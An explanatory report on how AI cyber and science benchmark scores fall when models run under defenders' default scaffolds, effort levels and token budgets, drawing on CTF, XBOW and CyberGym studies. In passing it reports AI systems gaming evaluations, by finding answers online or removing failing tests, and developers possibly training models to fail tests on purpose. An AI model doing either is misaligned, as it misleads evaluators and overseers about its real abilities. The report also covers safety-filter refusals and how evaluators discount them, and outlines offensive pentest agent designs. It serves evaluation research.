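# How far AI cyber and science scores fall under the tools and budgets defenders ordinarily use

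## The same model under test and in daily security work

A language model takes in text and produces text. A language-model agent combines a model with software that lets it run commands on a computer, read files, search the web, and use the results to choose its next step. Security teams use agents to review code, write patches and search logs for signs of a break-in. AI companies, testing firms and government institutes also run agents to measure how capable a new model is at cyber and scientific tasks, and they publish the scores.

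Testers and security teams often run the same model under very different conditions. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do may give it many tries, a very large token budget, and tasks whose answers a computer can check. A security team may use a commercial product with its default settings, ask once, and then have to work out whether the answer is right. Anyone who buys a product based on a published test score needs to know how much of that score would remain under the security team's conditions.

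### How an agent works through a task

Much cyber testing uses capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), in which the solver must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a target system. A program can check the answer because the flag is a fixed string. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran a range of models on Cybench, a set of 39 CTFs from four competitions. They gave each model three tools, for running shell commands, running Python code and submitting an answer.

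In a typical attempt, the model reads the task and writes a command, perhaps to list the files that came with the challenge. The surrounding software runs the command in a sealed-off environment and adds the output to a record, which the model reads before writing another command. If an idea fails, the output usually shows it, and the model tries something else. Eventually the model submits a flag, and a program compares it with the stored one. Kassianik and colleagues allowed three submissions and cut an attempt off when its cost reached a cap, $2.10 in most of their runs. They did not tell the agents about the cap.

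The software around a model, called a scaffold or harness, consists of the prompts, tools, memory and loop. Kassianik and colleagues used a plain version of ReAct, a common type of scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are also scaffolds. A team that runs one of these general products with its default settings, without adapting it to the task, is using an off-the-shelf agent.

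Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers. A request from Claude Code to the model contains the user's message, standing instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation so far and any files in use (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). The model then produces its reply one token at a time. Its reasoning, commands and remarks to the user are all output tokens, which all cost the same.

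The context window is the most text a model can take in at one time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, which the company released in September 2026. A long attempt can exceed even this limit. The scaffold then performs compaction, replacing the earlier record with a summary, which frees space but loses detail. The scaffold in the Cybench runs did this whenever the record filled 90% of the window. OpenAI acknowledges in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that each compaction can drop the reason a fix failed or the way a component behaves. An agent without that reason may well repeat the failure. To address this, OpenAI gave Codex an option, experimental at launch, that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier context windows. The same model, run for the same number of tokens, can therefore have quite different information available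 late in an attempt, depending on the scaffold.

A token budget is the most text, reasoning included, that an agent may process over one whole attempt, and it can be far larger than the context window. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, allowed up to 100 million tokens per run in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a test of an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. That is about 95 times Astra's window.

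An attempt is one run from a clean start. The measure pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. pass@k can be much higher than pass@1. In one AISI test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with no active defenders, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but pass@10 would count the test as solved. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing firm Irregular, reports an average success rate of 59% on ten long attack scenarios, although Astra succeeded at least once on nine of them.

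Extra attempts help less than simple probability would suggest. On SRE-Bench, which tests working out what a compiled program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 55.9% to 68.7%. If every task had been equally hard for Sol and the attempts independent, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts (1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴). Most of Sol's failures must therefore have been on tasks it failed all four times.

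Correctness feedback tells the agent during the test whether its answer is right. An agent limited to three submissions still gets some, because it can infer that a flag was wrong if it is allowed to continue after submitting it. Kassianik and colleagues gave more help in a second set of tasks, in which agents investigated recorded security logs. After each wrong answer, the agent received the next hint and lost points. A team investigating a real intrusion has no stored answer to check its findings against.

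### The two sets of conditions

Commercial agents also have an effort level, which affects the length of the model's reasoning. According to Hallie, it also changes how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it continues through a long task before coming back to the user. The effort level does not set a token budget, so a model can still run long on low effort or finish early on high effort.

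The default effort settings are below the maximum. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the settings guide for Claude Code, lists Opus 5.5 as the default model on most routes and `medium`, the second lowest of five levels, as its default effort. OpenAI also sets GPT-6.1 Sol to `medium` by default. In Codex, the default model depends on the version and configuration. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* explains that administrators can choose the starting model and reasoning level for their staff.

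| Condition | High-effort test | Routine defensive use |
| - | - | - |
| Scaffold | A research scaffold, anything from a plain loop to one tuned for the tasks | Claude Code, Codex or a similar product with default settings |
| Effort level | Best score at any level (OpenAI, for GPT-6 Astra) | `medium` for Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) and GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) |
| Token budget | Up to 50 million per attempt on harder CTFs, 100 million in simulated networks (AISI) | No standard figure; subscriptions limit use over hours and weeks |
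| Attempts | 5 on each harder CTF, 10 on a simulated network (AISI) | No standard figure; each retry uses more of the allowance |
| Correctness feedback | A program can check the flag, and some tests allow several submissions | No stored answer; the team has to test or reproduce the finding |
| Staff time | Researchers prepare the tasks beforehand; a program can do the grading | No standard figure; someone has to review the output |
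| Safeguards | Off in OpenAI's exploit-writing tests (OpenAI) | On, unless the organisation has special access |

Some published tests don't belong in the middle column. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI says it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold to compare results across models, and acknowledges that this understates what the newest ones can do. AISI therefore publishes scores from budgets that differ by a factor of forty, and readers can learn little from a score without knowing its budget.

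The gaps in the right-hand column are harder to fill. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that Plus and Standard Business subscribers can send Astra between 5 and 45 messages in five hours, and a weekly limit may also apply. The range is wide because a message may be anything from a short question to the start of a long investigation. OpenAI warns that the allowance does not correspond to a fixed number of messages or tasks, and failed tasks still count against it. If a user reaches the limit partway through a piece of work, OpenAI says Codex can usually finish that turn, within fair-use limits. None of this can be converted into tokens per attempt, so a researcher who wants to imitate "ordinary use" has to choose a token budget and justify it.

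The vendor also doesn't always recommend the default for security work. In July 2026, Hallie advised keeping the default effort for most tasks. But Anthropic gives finding security vulnerabilities as an example of work for `max`, the highest level, while warning that `max` may bring diminishing returns and tends towards overthinking. The setting normally lasts for only one session. A team would probably change the effort level before hunting for vulnerabilities only if it had read the guide.

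Safeguards are a different obstacle because more tokens do not remove them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working exploits, when OpenAI ran it without the public product's safeguards. The released version would review code and write patches but refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. OpenAI said at launch that it planned to loosen this restriction through an access programme called Daybreak.

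When the safety filter flags a cybersecurity request to Opus 5.5, Claude Code re-runs it on the older Opus 4.8, and the session stays there until the user switches back. The session also keeps the effort level of the flagged request, so one that started at Opus 5.5's default continues at `medium`, although Opus 4.8 would normally run at `high`. Anthropic notes that CTF exercises and penetration tests often trigger the switch, sometimes on the first request, because that request already carries details of the user's files. A defender who tried to reproduce an Opus 5.5 benchmark score in Claude Code could therefore end up measuring Opus 4.8. Where no older model takes over, the score can fall to 0%. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its Cybench attempts in runs by Kassianik and colleagues, who attributed the result to the filter and did not take it as evidence that the model lacked the ability.

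### Which defender?

Defenders range from a bank with its own AI security engineers to a charity whose one IT officer has a subscription. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed the $20-a-month Plus plan as being for a few focused coding sessions each week. At the other end, OpenAI's *Codex rate card* sets no fixed rate limits for enterprise workspaces on flexible pricing, which pay in credits for what they use. Those without flexible pricing keep their plan's limits. Between these ends, Business customers can avoid the five-hour limit by buying Premium seats, according to OpenAI, and anyone with an API key can access a model directly at a price per token.

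A large firm can often afford high-effort runs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. That is more than four months of the Plus plan, but even ten runs would cost only about $850, far less than a security engineer's salary. The firm may instead lack engineers to build a scaffold around its own systems, as some security teams have done, and analysts to check what the agent reports. Published costs can omit this labor. Kassianik and colleagues note that their dollar figures exclude analyst review time.

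Large organisations do not always have better access than individuals. OpenAI launched Astra with access off by default for enterprise workspaces, so an individual subscriber could use it before a bank's administrator had approved it. Administrators can also cap the effort level in Claude Code or restrict which models staff may use. According to Anthropic, Claude Code defaults to Opus 5.5 for customers who connect through Anthropic, Amazon or Google, but to the much older Sonnet 4.5 for those who connect through Microsoft Foundry. Two teams that both ran Claude Code with its default settings can therefore have used models more than a generation apart. The company's strongest line, Fable, is not the default on any plan.

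Kassianik and colleagues argue that tests should report success at a stated cost, because every reasoning step, log search and outside lookup in daily security work uses up budget. That seems right, but no single cost would suit every defender. At AISI's price per token, cutting a run from 100 million tokens to 2.5 million would reduce its cost from $85 to about $2. If the cut sharply lowered the score, a charity's IT officer would have reason to care, while a bank could pay the $85.

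## What the elicitation gap is and how it is measured

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators do it by improving prompts, tools and scaffolds, allowing more attempts, and spending more compute. Some also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. An elicitation gap is the difference between a model's scores on the same tasks at two stated levels of elicitation. For example, if a security team cuts its token budget to save money, the elicitation gap is the resulting drop in the model's score.

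For a model M, a set of tasks T, and conditions A and B:

gap = S(M, T, A) − S(M, T, B)

S is the score, usually the percentage of tasks solved. A and B are full descriptions of a run, including the scaffold, effort level, token budget, number of attempts, correctness feedback, safeguards and scoring rule. The gap is negative if the model does better under B, which can happen even when A is the more elaborate set-up.

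Readers can interpret a "30-point elicitation gap" only if they know which two conditions were compared and on which tasks. Extra attempts raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 11 points on SRE-Bench and by 31 points in Irregular's attack scenarios, but we can't predict from either gain what Astra would score in Codex at `medium` effort.

Chance can produce a gap too. Suppose an evaluator runs the 39 Cybench tasks once under condition A and once under condition B, and the agent solves seven tasks only under A and two only under B. The gap is five tasks out of 39, or about 13 percentage points. If the conditions made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 18% of the time. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends several trials per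 task to reduce this uncertainty.

Evaluators can also inflate a gap by tuning prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score. The Network describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keep 20–30% unseen for the final test. This split is hard to use with small cyber benchmarks. On Cybench, it would leave 8 to 12 tasks for the final score, so one task would move the result by 8 to 13 percentage points.

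### Ceiling, attacker and defender

People use "elicitation gap" for at least three different comparisons with a test score.

The ceiling gap is the difference between a model's test score and the highest score it could achieve with any prompts, tools and budget. Nobody can measure this gap directly because nobody knows what the best conditions are. If another team later gets a higher score from the same model on the same tasks, the original gap was at least as large as the improvement, allowing for chance.

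The attacker gap is the difference between the test score and the score a skilled attacker would get. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an imagined attacker eight hours on an H100 (a high-end AI chip) and five ways to improve an agent. The attacker could allow more attempts or more steps per attempt, have the model rewrite its prompt after a failure, train it on its own successes, or have it redesign its workflow. The success rate on 36 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from a high-school competition rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline. The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, which is now old, so the figure is a poor guide to what current attackers could achieve.

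An attacker can also do worse than a test score suggests. Wei and colleagues point out that a real login page may lock an account after several failures, whereas a program on the attacker's own computer allows unlimited retries. A pass@10 score would overstate what an attacker could do against such a login page.

The defender gap is the difference between the test score and the result in routine defensive use. Evaluators can measure this gap, unlike the ceiling gap, by running the same tasks through an off-the-shelf agent with default settings and a stated budget.

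If a tester builds a better scaffold and publishes a higher score, the ceiling gap shrinks but the defender gap grows, because the security team's product has not changed.

### Why risk evaluators aim high

Risk evaluators want to know whether a model could help someone do serious harm. A model that completes a simulated attack without cheating has the ability, but one that fails may lack it or may have run out of tokens, refused, or lost part of its instructions to a software bug. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, treats its published estimates of how long a task models can complete as reasonable lower bounds. METR had spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models, and less on the rest.

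In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) gives three reasons to test a model with enhancements. Someone might steal the model or download an open version and then fine-tune it. Even if that is impossible, a widely used model will have many users trying many approaches, and an evaluator can't easily estimate the limit of what they will find. A developer might also have trained the model to fail particular tests, which is harder to get away with if the evaluator is trying to make the model succeed.

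High-effort tests are expensive, but in July 2026 AISI warned that developers and policymakers risk underestimating models if they rely on cheaper ones, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if its successes are genuine. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists ways in which models have scored without solving the task, such as finding the answers online or removing a test that fails. Extra elicitation doesn't turn the score into an upper bound. The Alignment Forum post *When does capability elicitation bound risk* notes that fine-tuning on human demonstrations can miss an ability if the model would do better with a strategy no human would use. Even when the score is a valid lower bound on what the model can do, a defender may get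 less from the model.

### Whose use the rules have in mind

METR's guidelines tell evaluators to give the model the best available tools, improve its performance on a set of development tasks, and then run a separate test set. Evaluators sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them. METR calls a failure spurious if a small fix would work across nearly all tasks. Its examples include refusals, instructions cut off by a bug, and an agent that submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. Evaluators may fix these problems and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, and work on the development tasks hasn't fixed the problem, the run still counts as a failure. Other failures, such as an agent checking every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, have fixes that would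 help on some tasks but hurt on others. METR lets evaluators choose how to treat these.

These rules suit a user with the time and skill to remove obstacles, so they can produce a score that no ordinary user would reach. Claude Fable 5's refusals on Cybench would count as spurious under METR's rules, but a subscriber blocked by the same filter would have solved none of the tasks. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet tried them in a full evaluation. It acknowledges that misclassifying failures can make a score too high or too low. METR hopes that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, but few security teams could spare that long to prepare an agent.

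AISI's approach also starts from risk. Under the checklist in its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025), researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures, and report both positive and negative results. The aim is to test models at the upper limit of their abilities. The weaker users AISI considers are attackers, who differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to compute.

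The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to companies whose models pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Signatories recognise that risk assessment should cover, as far as they can foresee, the software around a model and the computing resources available when it runs. According to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code's Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. Expected use could include a security team's daily work, though the purpose is still to assess risk. The Code also allows lighter tests during development that need not meet this standard, so a company can comply and still have some scores from weak elicitation.

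The AI companies' reported practices are in line with this. The Institute compared eight companies' practices with the Code in November 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted that Anthropic had used flexible token limits in cyber tests and reported pass@5 in some tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. A safety-framework document from METR (2025), which follows the Code's structure, likewise calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and adds safety margins. OpenAI reported Astra's best score at any effort level, with safeguards off for exploit writing. Those conditions are also closer to a capable misuser's than to a subscriber's.

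The International Network's July 2026 guidance comes closest to a rule for measuring the defender gap. It is for outside evaluators, including those who help businesses and governments decide how to adopt AI. The Network says elicitation need only aim for the level of performance relevant to the question, not the upper bound. An evaluator who wants to know typical performance should therefore test the model as people would use it, and should record every setting tried and discarded. The guidance mainly covers tests simpler than agent runs, though the Network says many of its practices apply to agent runs too. It recommends no budget for ordinary use and does not settle whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

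### Separating the effects of scaffold, attempts and budget

Suppose a published score came from a tuned scaffold, five attempts and 50 million tokens per attempt, while a security team used Claude Code once with 2 million tokens. The gap between their scores could then come from the scaffold, the number of attempts or the token budget per attempt. To separate these effects, an evaluator can start from the test conditions and change one at a time. The evaluator also needs to track total token use, because five attempts at 50 million tokens each can use 250 million.

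The next step is to test the changes in combination. Three conditions with two settings each give eight combinations, and five conditions give 32, so the number of runs grows quickly. Starace's comparison of three scaffolds on five models required 6,255 runs. Wei and colleagues first tested their improvements separately and then compared them under the same compute budget. That comparison shows where an attacker could best use limited compute, but not how much the improvements would achieve together.

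Combinations matter because the effects may not add up. In this invented example, a model makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks:

| | 50 million tokens | 2 million tokens |
| - | - | - |
| Tuned scaffold | 80% | 60% |
| Off-the-shelf agent | 50% | 45% |

The tester used the tuned scaffold with 50 million tokens, and the security team has the off-the-shelf agent with 2 million. The defender gap between these two setups is 35 points. Starting from the test setup, changing only the scaffold lowers the score by 30 points, and changing only the budget lowers it by 20. Those losses add up to 50 points, more than the actual gap, because the off-the-shelf agent benefits less from a large budget than the tuned scaffold does. It may stop early. After the switch to the off-the-shelf agent, the smaller budget lowers the score by only 5 more points.

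The security team would see different effects. It would gain 5 points from more tokens alone, 15 from the tuned scaffold alone, and 35 from both together. The 15 points beyond the sum of the separate gains are the interaction (80 − 60 − 50 + 45). A team that tried only a larger budget would conclude that tokens hardly matter, while a tester who tried only a smaller one would conclude that they matter a lot, and each conclusion would be right only for the scaffold used. Averaging the two estimates for each change gives 22.5 points for the scaffold and 12.5 for the budget, which add up to 35, but a team deciding what to buy needs the figures for its own starting point.

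One condition can also make up for another. If the 60% and 50% in the table were both 75%, either change alone would lower the score by only 5 points, but the two together would still lower it by 35. An evaluator who tested each change separately would wrongly conclude that the defender gap was small.

### Estimates from 2023 to 2026

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses training compute as a common unit to compare enhancements tested on different benchmarks. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with an enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3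 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues studied had gains of more than five times, and some exceeded 20 times. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training, although some methods made each use of the model at least 100 times more expensive. The estimates came from other researchers' published results, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single one and did not know how much the enhancements would achieve together. Because later enhancements might make a model more dangerous, they suggested a safety buffer, with protections starting before tests show a dangerous level of ability. AISI's 2025 protocol still cited a range of five to twenty times. These figures come from models several generations old, and a defender can't convert them into points lost on a benchmark.

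In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) reported the gap in percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of tasks with their simple scaffold, which had three tools and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The best public agent known to use the same model scored 62.2%, about 29 points more. Top agents typically had more compute, more tools or prompts written for the benchmark, so the difference can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

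Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores for January 2026 with low and high elicitation. They expected 54% and 87%, respectively, on SWE-bench Verified, but 55% and 66% on Cybench. They thought the Cybench gap was smaller because people had put far less work into raising scores there. A small gap can mean that people have done little elicitation work, or that scores have little room left to rise. Claude Opus 4.6 later averaged 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified over 25 trials, so no scaffold could add more than about 19 points.

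The 80.8% figure appears in *Frontier Lag*, an audit of published research by Gringras and Salahshoor (2026). They used a language model to screen 112,303 papers and found 18,574 that evaluated language models, in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Their "publication elicitation gap" compares the model a paper tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, the median difference was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The difference grew by about 4 points a year. But most papers did not say when they ran their tests, so the dates had to be estimated. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median was 3.52 points. Some of the larger figure may come from the estimated dates, although researchers who report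 dates may also choose newer models.

The audit found that only 21.2% of the papers on reasoning models with available full text disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Readers of the other papers can't describe one of the two conditions needed to calculate an elicitation gap.

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how losses from weaker models, tools, scaffolds and other conditions might compound. They multiply the fractions of performance that remain after each change and get about 12% of the frontier level. They acknowledge that this treats the losses as independent, and that four of the factors also involve a change of model. In the invented example above, the same method gives the security team a score of 37.5% (80% × 50/80 × 60/80), but its actual score is 45%.

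## Tuned scaffolds against off-the-shelf agents

A security team that installs Codex or Claude Code gets a scaffold designed for general programming. Many published cyber scores come from scaffolds that researchers designed for security work, so part of the defender gap comes from the difference in scaffolds. On web-hacking tasks using the same model family, specialised scaffolds have scored 5 to 10 percentage points above Codex. Other off-the-shelf agents fell much further behind, but in a few comparisons the off-the-shelf agent scored higher.

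### What a security scaffold adds

Scaffolds for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) add parts around an agent's basic loop of commands and results. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) describes two. MAPTA divides the work among a coordinator, a sandbox role and a validator. PentestGPT V2 has 38 purpose-built tools, a memory, an estimate of how hard the task is, and a search over possible lines of attack.

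A planner looks over the target first, names the likely weakness and sets out the steps. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs without one. In the first, the agent discovered at step 9 that a web application would show it anyone's order, but it guessed at unrelated addresses for several steps before returning to the orders and finding the flag. In the second, the agent found a way past a security filter by step 31, never used it, and spent its remaining steps searching the site's image files for the flag.

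Separate roles let one copy of the model check another's work. A helper can also read a long file and return only the answer, which keeps detail out of the main agent's context window. A memory preserves passwords, session cookies and failed ideas that compaction might drop. To search over attack paths, the agent keeps a list of possible attacks and switches when one looks unpromising, which matters most under a spending cap. A validation step requires the agent to prove a flaw with a working exploit before reporting it. On a CTF, the flag already provides much of this proof, so validation may help a team with no stored answer more than its effect on a score suggests.

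Bouchari and colleagues added some of these parts one at a time to a GPT-5 agent and tested each version on 30 web CTFs, with three runs per task and at most 50 steps per run. The single agent succeeded in 50% of runs. It succeeded in 56% with a reviewer that could block poor commands, and in 59% with a planner as well. The average cost per task fell from $0.90 to $0.59. The extra parts made the agent cheaper and more consistent, but all three versions solved the same number of tasks at least once, 19 of 30.

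Claude Code, running a different model, Opus 4.5, also solved 19 of the 30, in a single run at an average of $1.26 per task. Because the model changed too, the result can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. Bouchari and colleagues didn't repeat the run because they hit their usage limit after about three tasks a day, as would a security team on a similar plan.

Adding a planner can also lower the success rate. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared five arrangements of agents over 600 runs, using three models and 20 small vulnerable programs. A single agent that tested suspected flaws one after another confirmed the right flaw in 50.8% of runs, at $0.058 per confirmed finding. When a central planner chose one suspected flaw and the other agents pursued only that, the rate fell to 36.7%. Three agents working independently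 reached 64.2% at $0.143 per finding, but that arrangement is close to making three attempts and having a checker pick the best.

### From a specialised scaffold to three general agents

In July 2026, Dhakal and colleagues published the most direct measurement of what a team loses by using a general agent. They used the XBOW benchmark of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, where the agent receives a web address and has to break into the application to reach a flag. They planted a new random flag before every run, so a memorised one would not help, and counted a task as solved only if the flag appeared in the agent's transcript.

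Three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, each made two complete passes with GPT-5 at medium effort and a hard cap of $0.75 per task. None was modified for security work, but all ran on Kali Linux, which comes with penetration-testing tools. Their scores below are averages of the two passes, and those for MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 are the published ones.

| Scaffold | Model | Cap per task | Tasks solved | Cost per success |
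| - | - | - | - | - |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | Not matched | 76.9% | $0.27 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | $0.75 | 67.3% | $0.40 |
| OpenCode | GPT-5 | $0.75 | 53.4% | $0.21 |
| Pi | GPT-5 | $0.75 | 50.0% | $0.23 |
| PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | Not matched | 85% | Not available |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | $1.50 | 79.8% | $0.61 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | 92.3% | $0.72 |

Replacing MAPTA with default Codex lowers the GPT-5 score by 9.6 points. Replacing Codex with OpenCode lowers it by another 14, and Pi scores 3 points below OpenCode. The choice between off-the-shelf agents therefore mattered more than the step from a specialised scaffold to Codex. In the first pass, Codex solved 12 or 13 more tasks than the other two, a difference that chance would produce only about 2% of the time if the agents were equally good. OpenCode and Pi tended to stop earlier on tasks they were failing. Codex may also have had an advantage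 because OpenAI makes both the agent and the model.

The 9.6 points are a rough estimate of MAPTA's contribution. Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun MAPTA or PentestGPT V2, and neither system's budget matched the one they gave Codex. They also had to repair about 40 of the 104 applications, so Codex's tasks were not identical to those the other two systems attempted.

Scores also vary by chance. With GPT-5, 22 tasks changed outcome between the two Codex passes, which implies that a single pass's total typically varies by about three tasks either way. If the specialised systems vary as much, luck alone would rarely produce MAPTA's ten-task lead, but it could plausibly explain PentestGPT V2's lead over Codex on GPT-5.2, which is about five tasks, or 5.2 points. With a second pass, plain Codex beat both published scores, at roughly twice the cost.

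MAPTA also cost less, with total spending of $0.27 per solved task against $0.40 for Codex. Codex spent an average of $0.15 on the tasks it solved and $0.51 on those it failed, so a scaffold that stops failing attempts early could save a good deal. But giving up early can make a weak agent look cheap. OpenCode had the lowest spending per solved task in the table but left nearly half the tasks unsolved.

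With GPT-5.5, plain Codex solved 96 of the 104 tasks (92.3%) in each pass. That beats the best published figure for PentestGPT V2, 91% with Opus 4.5. The higher cap explains only part of the improvement, because GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for $0.75 or less each. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that a run with a real $0.75 cap might have gone differently. They had no result from a specialised scaffold running GPT-5.5 for comparison, but such a scaffold could have added at most 7.7 points.

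### Prompts, tools and the machine

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest way to tune an agent. Dhakal and colleagues tested two prompts on Codex with GPT-5. One put detailed security instructions in the task, and the other supplied them as a full system prompt. Over two passes, the detailed version averaged 58.7% and the system prompt 61.5%, against 67.3% for the default. Both cost about 17% more than the default. An agent that spends more on each task reaches a $0.75 cap sooner, which may explain some of the loss. The system prompt nearly matched the default on its second pass, with 68 tasks against 70, so the evidence against it is weaker than the evidence against the detailed version.

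*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (2026) tested ten models on the 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench. Moving the agent from ordinary Ubuntu Linux to a Kali machine with more than 100 security tools raised the solve rate by 9.5 percentage points. Automatically generated prompts and tips for each category of challenge often lowered scores when the agent already had good tools.

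That is about as much as MAPTA gained over Codex, and a team can install Kali for free. The plain Codex in the XBOW comparison ran on Kali, so it was better equipped than Codex on an ordinary office computer. A team that installs only the agent could see a gap larger than 9.6 points, though nobody has measured this on XBOW.

CyberGym is closer to the work of a software security team. It consists of 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives the source code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The input must crash the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym*, ran four scaffolds with GPT-4.1 at an average of about $2 per task:

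| Scaffold | Designed for | Success rate |
| - | - | - |
| EnIGMA | CTFs | 7.2% |
| Codex | General coding | 7.4% |
| Cybench agent | CTFs | 9.0% |
| OpenHands | General coding | 9.4% |

The specialised scaffolds had no advantage here. The four agents solved rather different tasks, judging by their combined coverage of 18.4%. Reasoning effort made more difference than the choice of scaffold. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 in OpenHands solved 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning.

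A scaffold tuned for CyberGym did much better. *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, by depthfirst, a company that sells an automated security system, describes how the company raised its agent's score on 50 development tasks. The agent began at 30% with GPT-5. When an input caused no crash, it often concluded that the test program was broken and stopped looking. Telling the agent in a few sentences that the right input would cause a crash raised the score to almost 38%. Letting it add debugging messages to the program and recompile it added only about 3 more points, because the agent often didn't use the option. A separate agent dedicated to that job raised the score to 48%, and short-lived helper agents raised it to about 51%.

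The finished system scored about 53% on roughly 1,320 other tasks. Each of the 50 development tasks is worth 2 points, so the effects of individual steps are uncertain, but the overall gain is too large to be chance. The 90% improvement in depthfirst's headline is harder to accept as a measure of the scaffold, because it compares the system with a 28% score from a different model, Sonnet 4.5. The company also left out about 130 tasks in another format, and acknowledges that a system designed around CyberGym isn't directly comparable with general agents. Soon afterwards, Anthropic reported 50% for its new Opus 4.5.

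Some of depthfirst's gain came from information and access that the standard test doesn't provide. A team checking its own software can normally rebuild the program and add debugging messages, and it can describe its test set-up to Codex in a paragraph. The depthfirst prompt corrected a specific mistaken assumption, whereas the security prompts that failed on XBOW gave general instructions that the agent may not have needed.

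Added tools and instructions still make a large difference on some defensive work with a newer model. *CTIFoundry* (2026) covers threat intelligence, which includes matching reports of attacks to catalogues of known weaknesses and techniques. GPT-5.4 in mini-swe-agent, a very simple scaffold, scored 0.610 out of 1 overall. It scored 0.746 with purpose-built tools, 0.672 with a written procedure for each task, and 0.829 with both. Most of the improvement came on tasks where the tools could look up the answer. One of these rose from 0.317 to a perfect score, while a task that required more synthesis stayed at 0.80.

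### Against the scaffolds that testers use

A commercial product might well do better than the simple scaffolds that testers often use. In February 2026, METR checked whether it had been underestimating models for this reason. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The tasks are mostly software work rather than security work.

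METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. Triframe is METR's own more elaborate scaffold. Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several rate the proposals, then Triframe takes the best-rated action. To see how easily the rankings could change, METR resampled its results at random, a method called bootstrapping. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which somewhat favours Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

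The budgets were generous, at 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR worried that Claude Code might need more, but raising its budget to 32 million barely changed the result. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, which might suit Codex better, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. METR also made small changes to both products, such as telling the agents how many tokens they had left, and thought that prompting them not to give up early might help moderately.

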